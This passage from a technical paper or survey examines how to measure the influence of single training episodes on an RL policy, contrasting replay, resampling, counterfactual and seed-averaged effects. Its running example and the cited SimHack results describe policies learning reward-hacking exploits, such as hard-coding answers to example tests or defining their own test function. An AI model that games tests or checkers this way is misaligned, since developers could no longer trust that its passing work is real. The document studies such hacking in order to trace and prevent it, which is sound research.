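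A second natural direct effect starts from a run that lacks the episode and adds it while keeping D(0). It can differ greatly from the replay effect, which keeps D(1), the data the original run collected. After learning from the first exploit, the policy exploits again with probability 0.803. The replay effect is therefore 0.097 in 80.3% of cases and 0.703 in the rest, which averages 0.216. With D(0), the probability of a second exploit is only 0.100, and the average effect is 0.642. Both averages measure the optimization channel alone. They differ because the effect of a first exploit depends on the later data: it is small when another exploit follows and large when none does. So "the direct effect of the episode" is ambiguous even after the sampling channel is removed.

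Replay has an advantage over mediation analysis in medicine. A patient cannot skip a drug and still take the aspirin that the drug would have made them take. Y(0, D(1)) combines two such mutually exclusive histories, so medical researchers usually have to infer it from assumptions. In reinforcement learning, a computer can produce it by training a policy on the recorded later data without the episode.

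### What replay has going for it

Once the history is recorded, replaying it involves no new randomness, so there is no need to average over possible futures. This matters because, as Liu and colleagues point out, removing one record often changes the final policy only negligibly, while the randomness of new interactions makes retrained runs vary widely. Replay avoids this variation because every run trains on the same later data.

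Replay also skips generating new answers, which took about nine times as long as computing the gradients in the timings of Zhu and colleagues. It still needs a separate training run for every removed episode, but because it trains on a fixed sequence of data, methods from supervised learning can approximate its result. Rege traces the idea to supervised learning, where Hara and colleagues (2019) and later Wang and colleagues defined the influence of a training example for one particular training run instead of over all possible orders of the data.

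Replay also keeps the later data that produced the actual policy, so its answer doesn't depend on data that hypothetical policies would have collected. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which recorded updates affected a released model.

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper by four of the six people who later wrote the paper on RL-IF, defines influence by replay. It calls this replay-LOO, for leave-one-out, and uses it to isolate the optimization channel. An early record scores well if it moved the policy towards what a later, better-performing policy does. Because the scores track the results of retraining on the recorded batches, the paper uses them to select data when training again on those batches, without collecting new episodes. It reports that the policy then needs less interaction to learn.

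In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested estimates of the replay effect by removing single records, retraining on the unchanged later batches, and measuring the result one to five rounds later. The plain inner product of two gradients closely matched the retraining at one round but failed at longer horizons. An estimate that followed the shift through each later update kept a high correlation with the retraining, which decayed slowly as the horizon grew. Because the later data were fixed in both the estimate and the retraining, these tests give no evidence on whether the replay resembles what would have happened without the record.

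Their filtering experiments give less direct evidence on that question. The method trains a policy for a few rounds, scores the records, returns to the starting weights and trains again on the same batches without the worst-scoring records. Across six simulated control tasks, it needed on average 42.8% fewer collected episodes than standard training to reach the same performance. When they varied the window from one round to ten on two robot-walking tasks, the benefit levelled off at about five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse. They had limited the window because the recorded data stop matching the policy being trained when the window is long. The result is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show whether the longer windows made the scores worse or the retraining worse.

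### Learning from another agent's experience

An older study gives striking evidence against treating a recorded stream as neutral training data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. The active agent learned by playing. The passive agent never played during training, but learned from the same batches in the same order. The two agents had the same architecture and learning rule but different random starting weights.

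Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been sufficient for the active agent. This held across 57 games and several other environments and kinds of agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in, on average, more than three-quarters of the states the active agent visited.

The proposed explanation is that the passive agent misjudges actions that rarely occur in the data. These agents estimate the value of every action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. The active agent's stream contains few examples of actions it rated poorly, so the passive agent has little data for estimating their values. If an estimate is too high, the passive agent prefers a bad action, and because it never acts during training, it gets no scores of its own to correct the estimate. An active agent with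 the same wrong estimate would try the action, get a poor score and lower the estimate. Making the active agent act more randomly, which adds examples of the rare actions, narrowed the gap.

In a second design, the researchers trained one agent for a while, froze a copy, and used the copy to generate data for the original to learn from. The original started with the same trained weights as the policy generating its data, but its performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. When 10 to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at half it disappeared.

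In a replay without one episode, the altered policy learns from data that the original policy collected, as the passive agent does. If the missing episode would have discouraged a bad action, the altered policy may come to favour that action, and the recorded history can correct this only if the original policy happened to try the action. The replay effect would then overstate the episode's contribution, because in real training the policy would soon have tried the action itself and learned that it was bad.

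This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how often replay goes wrong. Ostrovski and colleagues studied agents that learn action values, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO don't choose actions by comparing estimated values. Their passive agents also either differed from the active ones in every starting weight or trained for a long time on a frozen policy's data. A replayed policy at first differs from the original by only one episode's update, and with a low learning rate and a short history, the two may stay close.

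The experimenter can check whether the altered policy fits the recorded history by comparing the probability it assigns to each recorded action during the replay with the probability saved from the original run. If the ratio of the two probabilities stays close to 1, the altered policy could easily have produced the same history. In the two-round example the ratio is 0.125, which suggests that the recorded data belong to a different policy.

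## Rerunning training from that point with new rollouts

When the recorded episodes no longer suit the changed policy, the experimenter can have that policy generate new ones. The second run starts from the same checkpoint and skips the same update, but then trains in the ordinary way. The policy acts, the checker scores what it did, and the algorithm updates on the result. This procedure measures what Rege calls the conditional interventional target, referred to here as the *resampling effect*.

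### Holding the prefix fixed

Let h be the prefix that ends with episode k. Let c be one possible sequence of later episodes, and let Q_w(c | h) be the probability that training goes on to produce c when episode k has weight w. The final weights after learning from h and then c are θ_w(h, c). The expected final measurement is

Ψ(w) = sum over all c of [ Q_w(c | h) × f(θ_w(h, c)) ]

and

resampling effect = Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)

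The weight w appears in θ_w, which captures its effect through optimization, and in Q_w, which captures its effect through sampling. Replay changes only θ_w. Liu and colleagues define a leave-one-out quantity that also includes the effect of removing the episode on later sampling, though like Rege they subtract in the opposite order.

Both terms of the subtraction start from the same h, which is possible because the weight on episode k takes effect only after the episode ends. Skipping its update can't change any prompt, answer or reward up to that point, so the prefix is equally likely in both runs.

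If the experimenter also fixed every round after k, the changed policy could not affect later episodes, and the definition would reduce to replay. If the experimenter fixed only the rounds before k, episode k would be random again. In the two-round example, nine out of ten first episodes would then be honest, with no exploit to remove. Averaging over the past as well gives a sensible quantity, which the next section covers, but it is no longer about this particular exploit.

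In a real run, the prefix has to include the rest of episode k's batch. The policy writes all the answers in a batch before it learns from any of them, so the other answers would exist whether or not the learner used episode k. The experimenter also has to specify which later random events to redraw. The definition averages over everything random after the prefix: the policy's choices, the environment, the order of the prompts and the shuffling of minibatches. Keeping the original prompt order and redrawing only the answers measures a narrower effect, which may be what a developer wants if the prompt order was never going to change.

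In the example, the later data consist of a single action, so the sum has two terms on each side.

| Update from the first exploit | Chance of an exploit in round two | Final p after that exploit | Final p after an honest action | Expected final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.803 | 0.880 |
| Skipped | 0.100 | 0.803 | 0.100 | 0.170 |

The resampling effect is 0.880 − 0.170 = 0.710. The replay effect of the same exploit was 0.097 with recomputed probabilities. A later section covers Rege's theorem, which explains the gap between the slopes of the two effects.

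### One rerun and the average of many

A run without the first update ends at 0.803 with probability 0.1 and at 0.100 with probability 0.9, so no single rerun ends at the average of 0.170. A developer who reruns training once and subtracts the result from the original policy's 0.900 will find an effect of 0.800 nine times in ten, and 0.097 otherwise.

The result with the episode also needs averaging, because the recorded run's 0.900 was only one draw. About one run in five from the same checkpoint, with the exploit's update kept, would have ended at 0.803. Subtracting the average rerun without the episode from the recorded result gives 0.729, which overstates the first exploit's influence by 0.019 because of luck in round two.

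An average can also describe a policy that no run produces. An experimenter worried that training will produce a policy that exploits most of the time can measure the probability of that outcome directly. Every run that keeps the first update ends with p above one half, compared with one in ten of the runs that skip it, so the effect on this probability is 0.9.

The number of reruns needed depends on the noise. In the example, the final p has a standard deviation of 0.211 across reruns without the update and 0.039 across reruns with it. With n reruns on each side, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.214 divided by the square root of n. Thirty-two reruns a side would give a standard error of about 0.038, which is small compared with an effect of 0.710. If the effect were 0.01 and the noise the same, reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 1,800 reruns a side.

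Single episodes in real runs probably look more like the second case. For that reason, Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of 4,096 recorded steps at a time in their main test, as many steps as a whole round collected in their main runs on the two simulated robots. They trained for two rounds, let the updated policy collect new data, and repeated the retraining 32 times for each of 100 subsets. That makes 3,200 short reruns per robot, before any repetition with other seeds. They did attempt single removals in FrozenLake, the grid game, where they used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects over two rounds. Retraining on this scale for one episode after another is not practical for a large language model trained over hundreds of rounds.

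Giving both runs the same random numbers can reduce the noise. Suppose that in round two the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the policy takes the exploit if u is at most p. If the runs with and without the update share u, the standard deviation of the difference falls only from 0.214 to 0.208, because p is 0.803 for one policy and 0.100 for the other, and the same u gives them different actions 70% of the time. Sharing helps much more when the two policies are nearly identical, since they then almost always take the same action. Even then the benefit fades over a long run, because the policies learn from different data once one action differs.

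### What would have happened in this very run

Shared random numbers also let an investigator ask whether the run that produced a particular model, with the random draws it actually had, would have turned out differently without the update, whereas the resampling effect describes what tends to follow from the prefix with and without it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compare such counterfactual questions with medical malpractice cases, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach of duty.

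*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. After an *intervention* on a model, one can only draw new outputs, unrelated to the output already observed. A *counterfactual* keeps the randomness that produced the observed output and changes the model.

In the example, the recorded second action was an exploit, so u is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.803. The changed policy would exploit only if u were at most 0.100, which has probability 0.100 / 0.803 = 0.125. The expected final p in the counterfactual is therefore 0.188, and the effect for this run is 0.900 − 0.188 = 0.712. The probability that the second exploit would not have happened without the first is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

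If the recorded second action had been honest, u would have been above 0.803, the changed policy would also have acted honestly, and the effect would have been 0.703. Averaging 0.712 and 0.703, weighted by the probabilities of the two recorded futures, gives 0.710, the resampling effect. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that the average of the counterfactual results over the observed runs equals the interventional result.

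But the number 0.712 depends on the rule for sharing u. Suppose the original policy exploits when u is at most 0.803, while the changed policy exploits when u is above 0.900. Each policy still exploits at the same rate as under the first rule, so no number of reruns could distinguish the two rules. Under the new rule, though, no value of u that produced the recorded exploit would make the changed policy exploit, so the effect is 0.800. Reruns alone can only narrow the effect to between 0.712 and 0.800.

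The usual way to choose a value within that range is to assume *monotonicity*, which means that a change that makes an action less likely never causes that action where it would not otherwise have occurred. With two actions, this assumption gives a single value, 0.712. The assumption is plausible, but we can't test it with data.

With more than two actions it is no longer enough. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 before a change and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 after it. The program lays the outcomes end to end along the line from 0 to 1 and picks the one that u lands on. Suppose it picked outcome 2 before the change. After the change, the same u gives outcome 3 if the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they lie in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. If outcome 3 were an honest answer and outcome 4 an exploit, the order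 in which the program lists its options would determine whether this run would have contained an exploit.

Oberst and Sontag find the first answer odd, because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition, *counterfactual stability*, under which the result can switch from one outcome to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the first. Their *Gumbel-max* model satisfies it. The program adds independent Gumbel noise, −log(−log *u*) with *u* uniform between 0 and 1, to the log-probability of each outcome and picks the outcome with the largest total. This reproduces the outcome probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the experimenter keeps the noise and changes the log-probabilities. In the four-outcome case, this model gives a third answer from the same data: outcome 2 again with probability 0.77 and outcome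 4 with probability 0.23.

Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, so researchers who want counterfactual text have mostly adopted this model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with two tokens. If the language model sampled "A" when its probability was 0.6, and a change raises that probability to 0.7, the counterfactual text must also contain "A". Ravfogel and colleagues studied a case closer to the present problem, in which the language model itself changes. They took a string produced by the original model, inferred noise that could have produced it, and passed the same noise through the altered model. In models such as GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, they found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions.

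Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that using Gumbel noise depends on an assumption, which is that the model picks each token by adding independent noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. Under that assumption, the noise has to be Gumbel to match a language model's probabilities. The assumption itself comes from a 1927 model of human judgement, and they defend it mainly by precedent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that, as a consequence, these token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that was observed. The same happens in the two-action example, where conditioning on the recorded exploit raises the changed policy's chance of exploiting from 0.100 to 0.125.

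Training software could avoid the inference by saving its random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student essays, records the Gumbel values during sampling and adds them to the new scores after the prompt changes. In the two-round run, a saved u would determine the outcome without averaging, and the changed policy would end at either 0.803 or 0.100. Even for this one run, the result depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, so renumbering the vocabulary could reverse it without changing any policy's probabilities. The stored noise also stops lining up in long texts, because after the first different token it applies to a different sentence. The resampling effect avoids both problems because it is 0.710 under every valid rule for sharing randomness.

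### Computing the effect from logs

Rerunning training requires the environment, and an investigator may have only records. Rege shows that, under certain conditions, the distribution of ordinary runs already determines the resampling effect. For a logged future c, multiply together one ratio for every later action:

Λ(c) = product over later rounds of [ probability of the logged action under the changed policy / its probability under the original policy ]

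Then

Ψ(0) = average over logged futures of [ Λ(c) × f(θ_0(h, c)) ]

With *importance weighting*, we replay each logged future without the episode, take the final measurement, and multiply it by how much more or less likely that future becomes when the learner skips the update. The replayed updates use recomputed probabilities, and this ratio multiplies only the final measurement, whereas PPO applies its ratio inside each update.

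In the example, a future with a second exploit has weight 0.100 / 0.803 = 0.125, and a future with an honest action has weight 0.900 / 0.197 = 4.56. Replaying the exploit without the first update ends at p = 0.803, so its weighted value is 0.125 × 0.803 = 0.100. Replaying the honest action ends at p = 0.100, so its weighted value is 4.56 × 0.100 = 0.456. Exploits make up 80.3% of the logged futures, so the average is 0.803 × 0.100 + 0.197 × 0.456 = 0.170, the correct value.

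A single log is not enough to compute this value. The recorded run would give an estimate of 0.100, and a run with an honest second action would give 0.456. The identity requires the distribution of futures that follow the same prefix, and a real training run provides only one sample from it. Estimating the value therefore still requires restarting training from the checkpoint many times with the episode kept. One set of these continuations can serve every episode in the batch, so each removal requires new replays but no new answers.

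The weights also become unstable as the number of later actions grows. They do little harm in the example, where the estimate from one log has a standard deviation of 0.142, compared with 0.211 for one direct rerun. But the mean squared weight is 4.12, and this factor multiplies across rounds, so ten later rounds with similar weights would give a mean square of about 1.4 million. Nearly all the logs would then have weights close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a few enormous ones. If a language model writes 512 answers a round and the ratio for each answer has a mean square of only 1.001, the mean square of the product after a hundred rounds is about 10^22.

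Unstable weights can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. At the learning rate of 10 tried earlier, an honest action after the first exploit has probability 0.0011 and weight 811. Nine times in ten, a set of 100 logs will contain no honest action. Every log in such a set contributes exactly 0.100, so the sample variance is zero, but the true expected value without the episode is 0.190.

Rege's identity requires *overlap*, meaning that any later history possible without the episode must also be possible with it. Otherwise, some of those histories could never appear in a log. Samplers that discard the least likely tokens can violate this condition because they set some probabilities to exactly zero. When removing the episode barely changes the later data, the weights stay near 1 and the method works well. It is least reliable for an episode that redirected the whole run, which is the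 sort a safety investigator is looking for.

The ratio in Λ contains only the policy's action probabilities. Everything else cancels because Rege assumes that the policy affects later data only through its actions, and that the rules for choosing tasks and assigning rewards don't otherwise depend on its weights. If this assumption is false, more logs would not fix the problem. The rules may depend on the recorded history, so a scheduler can pick tasks from logged success rates. However, a scheduler that tests the current weights on private questions and sets the difficulty from the result is acceptable only if the investigator knows how it responds. The same applies to a grader that changes as the policy changes.

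In the two-round run, two schedulers can produce identical logs but different resampling effects. The first always repeats the task. The second checks the policy's weights and repeats the task only if the policy exploits more than half the time. Otherwise it moves the policy to a task where nothing earns reward. After the first exploit, p is 0.803, so both schedulers repeat the task and the logs are identical. Without the first update, the second scheduler moves the policy and p stays at 0.100, so the resampling effect is 0.780 instead of the 0.710 under the first scheduler. Importance weighting gives 0.710 for both schedulers. Rege proves the general result with a family of environments that produce the same logs but respond differently to a changed learner.

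Oberst and Sontag describe a related failure in a simulation of sepsis treatment. They drew 1,000 patient histories under a good policy that had access to each patient's glucose and diabetes status, removed those two variables from the log, and trained a new policy on the rest. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the new policy would do better than the old one. On newly simulated patients, it did much worse.

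A direct rerun handles reactive schedulers and graders correctly if they are rerun too. If the experimenter restarts the policy but reuses the old task schedule, the rerun leaves out the environment's response, just as the weights do. Human responses are harder to handle. If engineers saw the exploit rate climb during the original run and patched the checker, a faithful rerun without the episode needs some rule for when they would have intervened.

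## Averaging the effect over random seeds

Reruns from a checkpoint keep everything that happened before the episode and redraw only what comes after it. A developer can also rerun training from the beginning many times, giving each run its own *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws the training program makes. The *seed-averaged effect* is the average difference that learning from the episode makes over all of those draws, including the ones made before the episode.

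### What a new seed changes

A seed can control the initial weights, the choice and order of tasks, the actions the policy samples, and any randomness in the environment. A robot controller that learns from scratch starts from random weights, so two seeds give two different starting policies. Reinforcement learning for a language model usually starts from an existing model, which every seed can share. *WinDOM* (2026) trains small models to find items on a computer screen. In its three GRPO runs, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the sampling of answers, while the starting weights were byte-for-byte identical.

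Other papers vary fewer sources of randomness. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a component that steers the prompts of a frozen language model. Its three seeds changed only how the program grouped and ordered the training questions. Repeating a run with the same seed still changed the average score by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across seeds, so the seed does not control all the randomness. For example, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

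"Averaged over three seeds" can thus mean different things. A developer who always trains on the same prompts in the same order wants an average that keeps the order fixed, while one who reshuffles the prompts for every run wants an average over different orders too.

### The episode in this slot

Call a position in the run, such as round one, a *slot*. Let

M(w) = average of f(final weights) over whole training runs, when the episode in slot k has weight w

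and

seed-averaged effect of slot k = M(1) − M(0)

Rege calls the corresponding slope *slot-level influence*. Skipping an update doesn't change the probability of any prefix, so the slot effect is the average of the resampling effects over all prefixes, weighted by prefix probability.

In the two-round example, the first episode is an exploit with probability 0.1, in which case skipping its update has an effect of 0.710. With probability 0.9 it is honest and gets no reward, and skipping its update has no effect. Averaged over seeds, the effect of the slot is 0.1 × 0.710 = 0.071.

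Although this number is ten times smaller, the recorded exploit is just as responsible for the recorded policy. Averaging over the past measures the effect of learning in round one instead of the effect of this episode.

With a language model, the chance of seeing the same episode again is practically zero. Even if the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, it will produce that exact answer less than once in a billion attempts, so we can't estimate the answer's effect by training with new seeds and waiting for it to reappear.

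The slot average also hides differences between occurrences. The two recorded exploits had resampling effects of 0.710 and 0.097, but their slots have the same effect, 0.071, because skipping either round leaves a run with a single update from p = 0.100 and therefore the same distribution of final policies.

A slot effect can combine the effects of different kinds of episodes. Here, dividing 0.071 by the one-in-ten chance of an exploit recovers 0.710 only because honest episodes don't change the policy. With a positive baseline they would, and the average would include their contribution as well as that of the exploits.

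### Episodes of this kind

An experimenter can instead write a rule that picks out episodes in any run, such as "the first exploit, whichever round it occurs in" or "every exploit". Applying the rule requires a detector that works on unseen episodes. The table shows the distribution of the final p under several such interventions on the two-round example.

| Training | Chance of ending at 0.100 | At 0.803 | At 0.900 | Mean final p | Effect on the mean |
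|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.241 | |
| Skip the round-one update | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Skip the first exploit's update, in whichever round | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| Correct the reward, so that exploits earn 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Correcting the reward doesn't remove any episodes. The policy still tries the exploit one time in ten but never learns from it, so that rate is the same at the end of every run as at the start. The 0.141 is an effect of the training *recipe*, which is everything the developer sets before the run starts, such as the reward, the prompts and the learning rate. Giving every exploit zero weight would have the same effect here, but not in GRPO, where an exploit's reward also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group.

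The correction completely eliminates the learned exploiting, but its average effect is only a fifth of the resampling effect of one recorded exploit, because the average includes the 81% of runs in which there was nothing to prevent. In the recorded run, which had two exploits, the same correction would have lowered the final p from 0.900 to 0.100.

### A mean that no run resembles

With the unchanged recipe, four runs in five leave the policy exactly as it started, and the rest produce a policy that exploits at least eight times in ten. The mean final p is 0.241, but no run produces a policy that exploits about one time in four.

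A recipe that took every run to 0.241 would have the same mean but would be much easier to catch, because a single test run would reveal the problem. A developer who tries the recipe in the example once has an 81% chance of seeing no change, and one who tries it three times has a 53% chance of seeing no change in any of the runs.

In some real results, the mean over seeds is far from the result of every run. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the original model almost never clicked the filter for remote jobs. Five training runs with different seeds produced models that clicked it on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the relevant screens. The mean is 53%, and no run was within 20 percentage points of it.

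Sahu and Pandey argue that a mean and standard deviation are the wrong summary for their hardest task, because the outcomes form two clusters and a single run has about a 30% chance of ending up in the bad one. They attribute 48% of the variance on that task to which data the run drew and at most 10% to the training seed. Nearly all the rest is nondeterminism between runs, so rerunning on the same data with new seeds would have missed about half of the variance.

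The evidence for two clusters is weak. It comes from ten runs on one task, and the statistical test gave p = 0.07. The training also combined GRPO with imitation of a stronger model's corrections, so some of the variation may not come from reinforcement learning.

### Attribution to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, build the spread of outcomes into the definition of influence. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset D. The influence of an example z is then

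influence of z = Δ( outcomes of training on D, outcomes of training on D without z )

Here "outcomes" means the distribution of one measurement over all possible training runs, and Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. Δ can be the mean with the example minus the mean without it. It can also be the change in variance, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues write as the variance without the example minus the variance with it. A third choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. It is never negative, so it shows the size of a change but not its direction.

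For the first slot of the two-round example, the difference in means is 0.071. The variance of the final p is 0.086 with the round-one update and 0.044 without it, so the update raises the variance by about 0.041. The Wasserstein distance is 0.213, three times the difference in means. It is larger because squaring gives extra weight to the 9% of outcomes that move from 0.803 to 0.100.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples that affect the spread of outcomes but have little effect on the mean. In an artificial regression task with one input variable, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different one shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more. With a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they predicted which examples to remove to reduce the variance while hardly changing the mean, and retraining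 confirmed the predictions.

They also retrained small networks without random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by influence. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the top tenth by effect on the mean and the top tenth by effect on the variance had 8% of their subsets in common. For the digit network the overlap was 11%. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so the subsets that moved the mean most were no more likely than others to be among those that moved the variance most. The comparison is coarse because they appear to have used only 20 subsets, the number that matches the largest possible distance they give between two rankings, 200.

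Averaging over seeds also showed that leave-one-out predictions could be accurate even when individual runs made them look useless. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared individual runs on the concrete data, the correlation between the predicted and actual results of removing single examples was close to 0. When they compared averages over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%, because the effects were real but much smaller than the noise.

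The definition carries over to online reinforcement learning if the experimenter removes an input to training. Prompts, the reward and the learning rate all exist before the run, so the distributional influence of a prompt is well defined. But an episode is produced by the run itself, so there is no distribution of runs "trained on the dataset without this episode" to compare with.

The method for estimating influence without retraining doesn't work unchanged in online reinforcement learning. It trains several models and adjusts each one's parameters by an estimate of how they would change if the example had less weight. The formula for that change assumes that the program picks batches from a file, so in online training it leaves out the sampling channel.

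### Attribution to one model

An investigator who has one worrying model may not care what other seeds would have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish between predicting how a learning algorithm behaves on average and predicting how one specific model would have turned out with different data. They split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − mean outcome)² + variance of the outcomes

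A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. In the two-round example, even the best prediction for a new run, the mean of 0.241, has a typical error of 0.292, the standard deviation across seeds.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so that the same dataset always gives the same model. They call this *single-model data attribution*. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the training run and computes the exact slope of a measurement with respect to each training example's weight.

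To test the method, they retrained the model many times, each time without a random 1% of the training data, and compared the actual change in loss on test examples with the predicted change. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a slope describes only small changes well. Each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which is manageable for one question about one model but a lot for thousands.

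Averaging perfect single-model answers over many seeds gives the perfect answer for the learning algorithm, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, but the single-model answers can't be recovered from the average. In the two-round example, the effect of skipping round one averages 0.071 over seeds. We can't tell from that average whether the recorded run was one of the nine in ten where the effect was 0 or the one in ten where it was large.

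MAGIC was built for fixed datasets, and there are two ways to apply the single-model idea to online training. One is to treat the recorded episodes as the dataset. MAGIC would then compute the slope of the replay effect, because it reloads the same stored batches at every step. The other is to fix the random numbers and let the policy act again, which gives the counterfactual for this run.

The second way breaks MAGIC's requirement that the final measurement change smoothly with an example's weight, because sampling an action from fixed random numbers makes the measurement jump. Suppose the saved random number in round two is 0.5, so the policy exploits if p is at least 0.5. As the weight on the first episode falls from 1 to 0.61, p going into round two falls smoothly to 0.5. Just above a weight of 0.61, the policy exploits in round two and ends at p = 0.881. Just below it, the second action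 is honest and the policy ends at p = 0.500. The slope at a weight of 1 does not reflect this jump.

### How much training runs differ in practice

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most relevant measurement of variation between seeds, because it measured exploits. It reports 325 GRPO runs under 33 recipes, in which language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In one environment, the policy could define the function that was supposed to test its code. In another, it could hard-code the answers to the example tests in the prompt. The paper defines the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers use an exploit.

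For eight recipes, the larger model was run ten times each with different seeds. The ten runs were then repeatedly split into two groups of five, and the median onset of exploitation in one group was used to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average. The two groups also ranked the eight recipes somewhat differently, with a correlation of 0.67. So five full runs per recipe give a rough estimate of when five more will begin to exploit, and are not a very reliable way to decide which recipe is safer.

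Other measurements range widely. The three runs in *WinDOM* differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of its three tests. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains language agents that respond while input is still arriving, three GRPO runs had standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three kinds of task. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so part of the range may be due to chance.

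The spread between seeds also depends on what is measured. *QLPO* (2026), a paper on shortening the answers of reasoning models, trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with standard GRPO. Accuracy was 68.7 ± 0.5%, but average answer length was 9,256 ± 1,076, a spread of about 12%. Two runs that score about the same on the metric a developer tracks can therefore differ considerably in some other disposition.

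This variation determines how many runs are needed to average over seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs with the change and 16 without it, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99 of each. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.1 points, which would still be large for a single episode, would take about 39,000 of each.

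By the same standard, detecting the slot effect of 0.071 in the two-round example takes about 200 runs with the update and 200 without it. Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair reduces this to about 80 pairs, because the two runs are identical throughout in nine pairs out of ten. This benefit would shrink in a long training run, as it does for reruns from a checkpoint.

The effects of recipes and prompts are large enough to study. Deng and colleagues further reduced the computation needed by using a simulator. It tracks the probability that the policy solves, exploits or fails each prompt, and learns from reference runs how reinforcing one kind of answer changes these probabilities. They fitted it on ten runs of the small model and simulated 100 runs for each recipe of the large one. It predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%, half the error of an estimate from five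 real runs. They also used it to choose four new orderings of the same prompts. In real training, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

The simulator also estimates how strongly reinforcing an exploit on one prompt raises the rate of exploits on the others. Sample answers to the three highest-ranked prompts included one that returned stored results for a few inputs and 0 for everything else. Such hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the example tests, but they came to dominate training. A developer can use a ranking like this to decide which prompts to inspect before the next run, whatever its seed, but not to identify the answer that started the exploiting in a finished run.

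## When replay and resampling disagree, and by how much

For the first exploit of the two-round run, replay gives an effect of 0.097 and resampling gives 0.710. The numbers differ partly because replay uses only the future that the original run collected, while resampling averages over all possible futures. Replay also leaves out the sampling channel. Rege separates these two causes algebraically.

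### Splitting the resampling effect

Put a hybrid between the two policies that the resampling effect compares: a policy that skipped the update but learns from the later data of the policy that kept it. With Q_w(c | h) again the probability of the future c and θ_w(h, c) the final weights, the step from one policy to the other splits into

resampling effect = sum over c of Q_1(c | h) × [ f(θ_1(h, c)) − f(θ_0(h, c)) ]

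 + sum over c of [ Q_1(c | h) − Q_0(c | h) ] × f(θ_0(h, c))

The top line is the replay effect averaged over the futures that the original policy might have collected. The bottom line is the *future term*, which measures how much the changed policy's final measurement depends on which policy collected the later data. This term is zero when the later data don't depend on the weights, as in supervised training.

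In the two-round example, the policy that kept the update ends at an expected p of 0.880. The hybrid trains on an exploit in round two with probability 0.803, which raises its p to 0.803. Otherwise its p stays at 0.100, so its expected p is 0.664. The policy that skipped the update and collects its own data ends at an expected p of 0.170. The average replay effect is therefore 0.880 − 0.664 = 0.216 and the future term is 0.664 − 0.170 = 0.494, for a total of 0.710. About 70% of the first exploit's effect comes from making a second exploit more likely.

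That percentage depends on the choice of hybrid. If the hybrid policy keeps the update but learns from the data of a policy that skipped it, the average replay effect is 0.642, the second direct effect computed earlier, and the future term is only 0.068. The replay effects under the two hybrids differ by 0.426, and arithmetic alone can't assign that difference to one channel. Researchers who claim that "70% of the influence went through sampling" need to state which hybrid they used.

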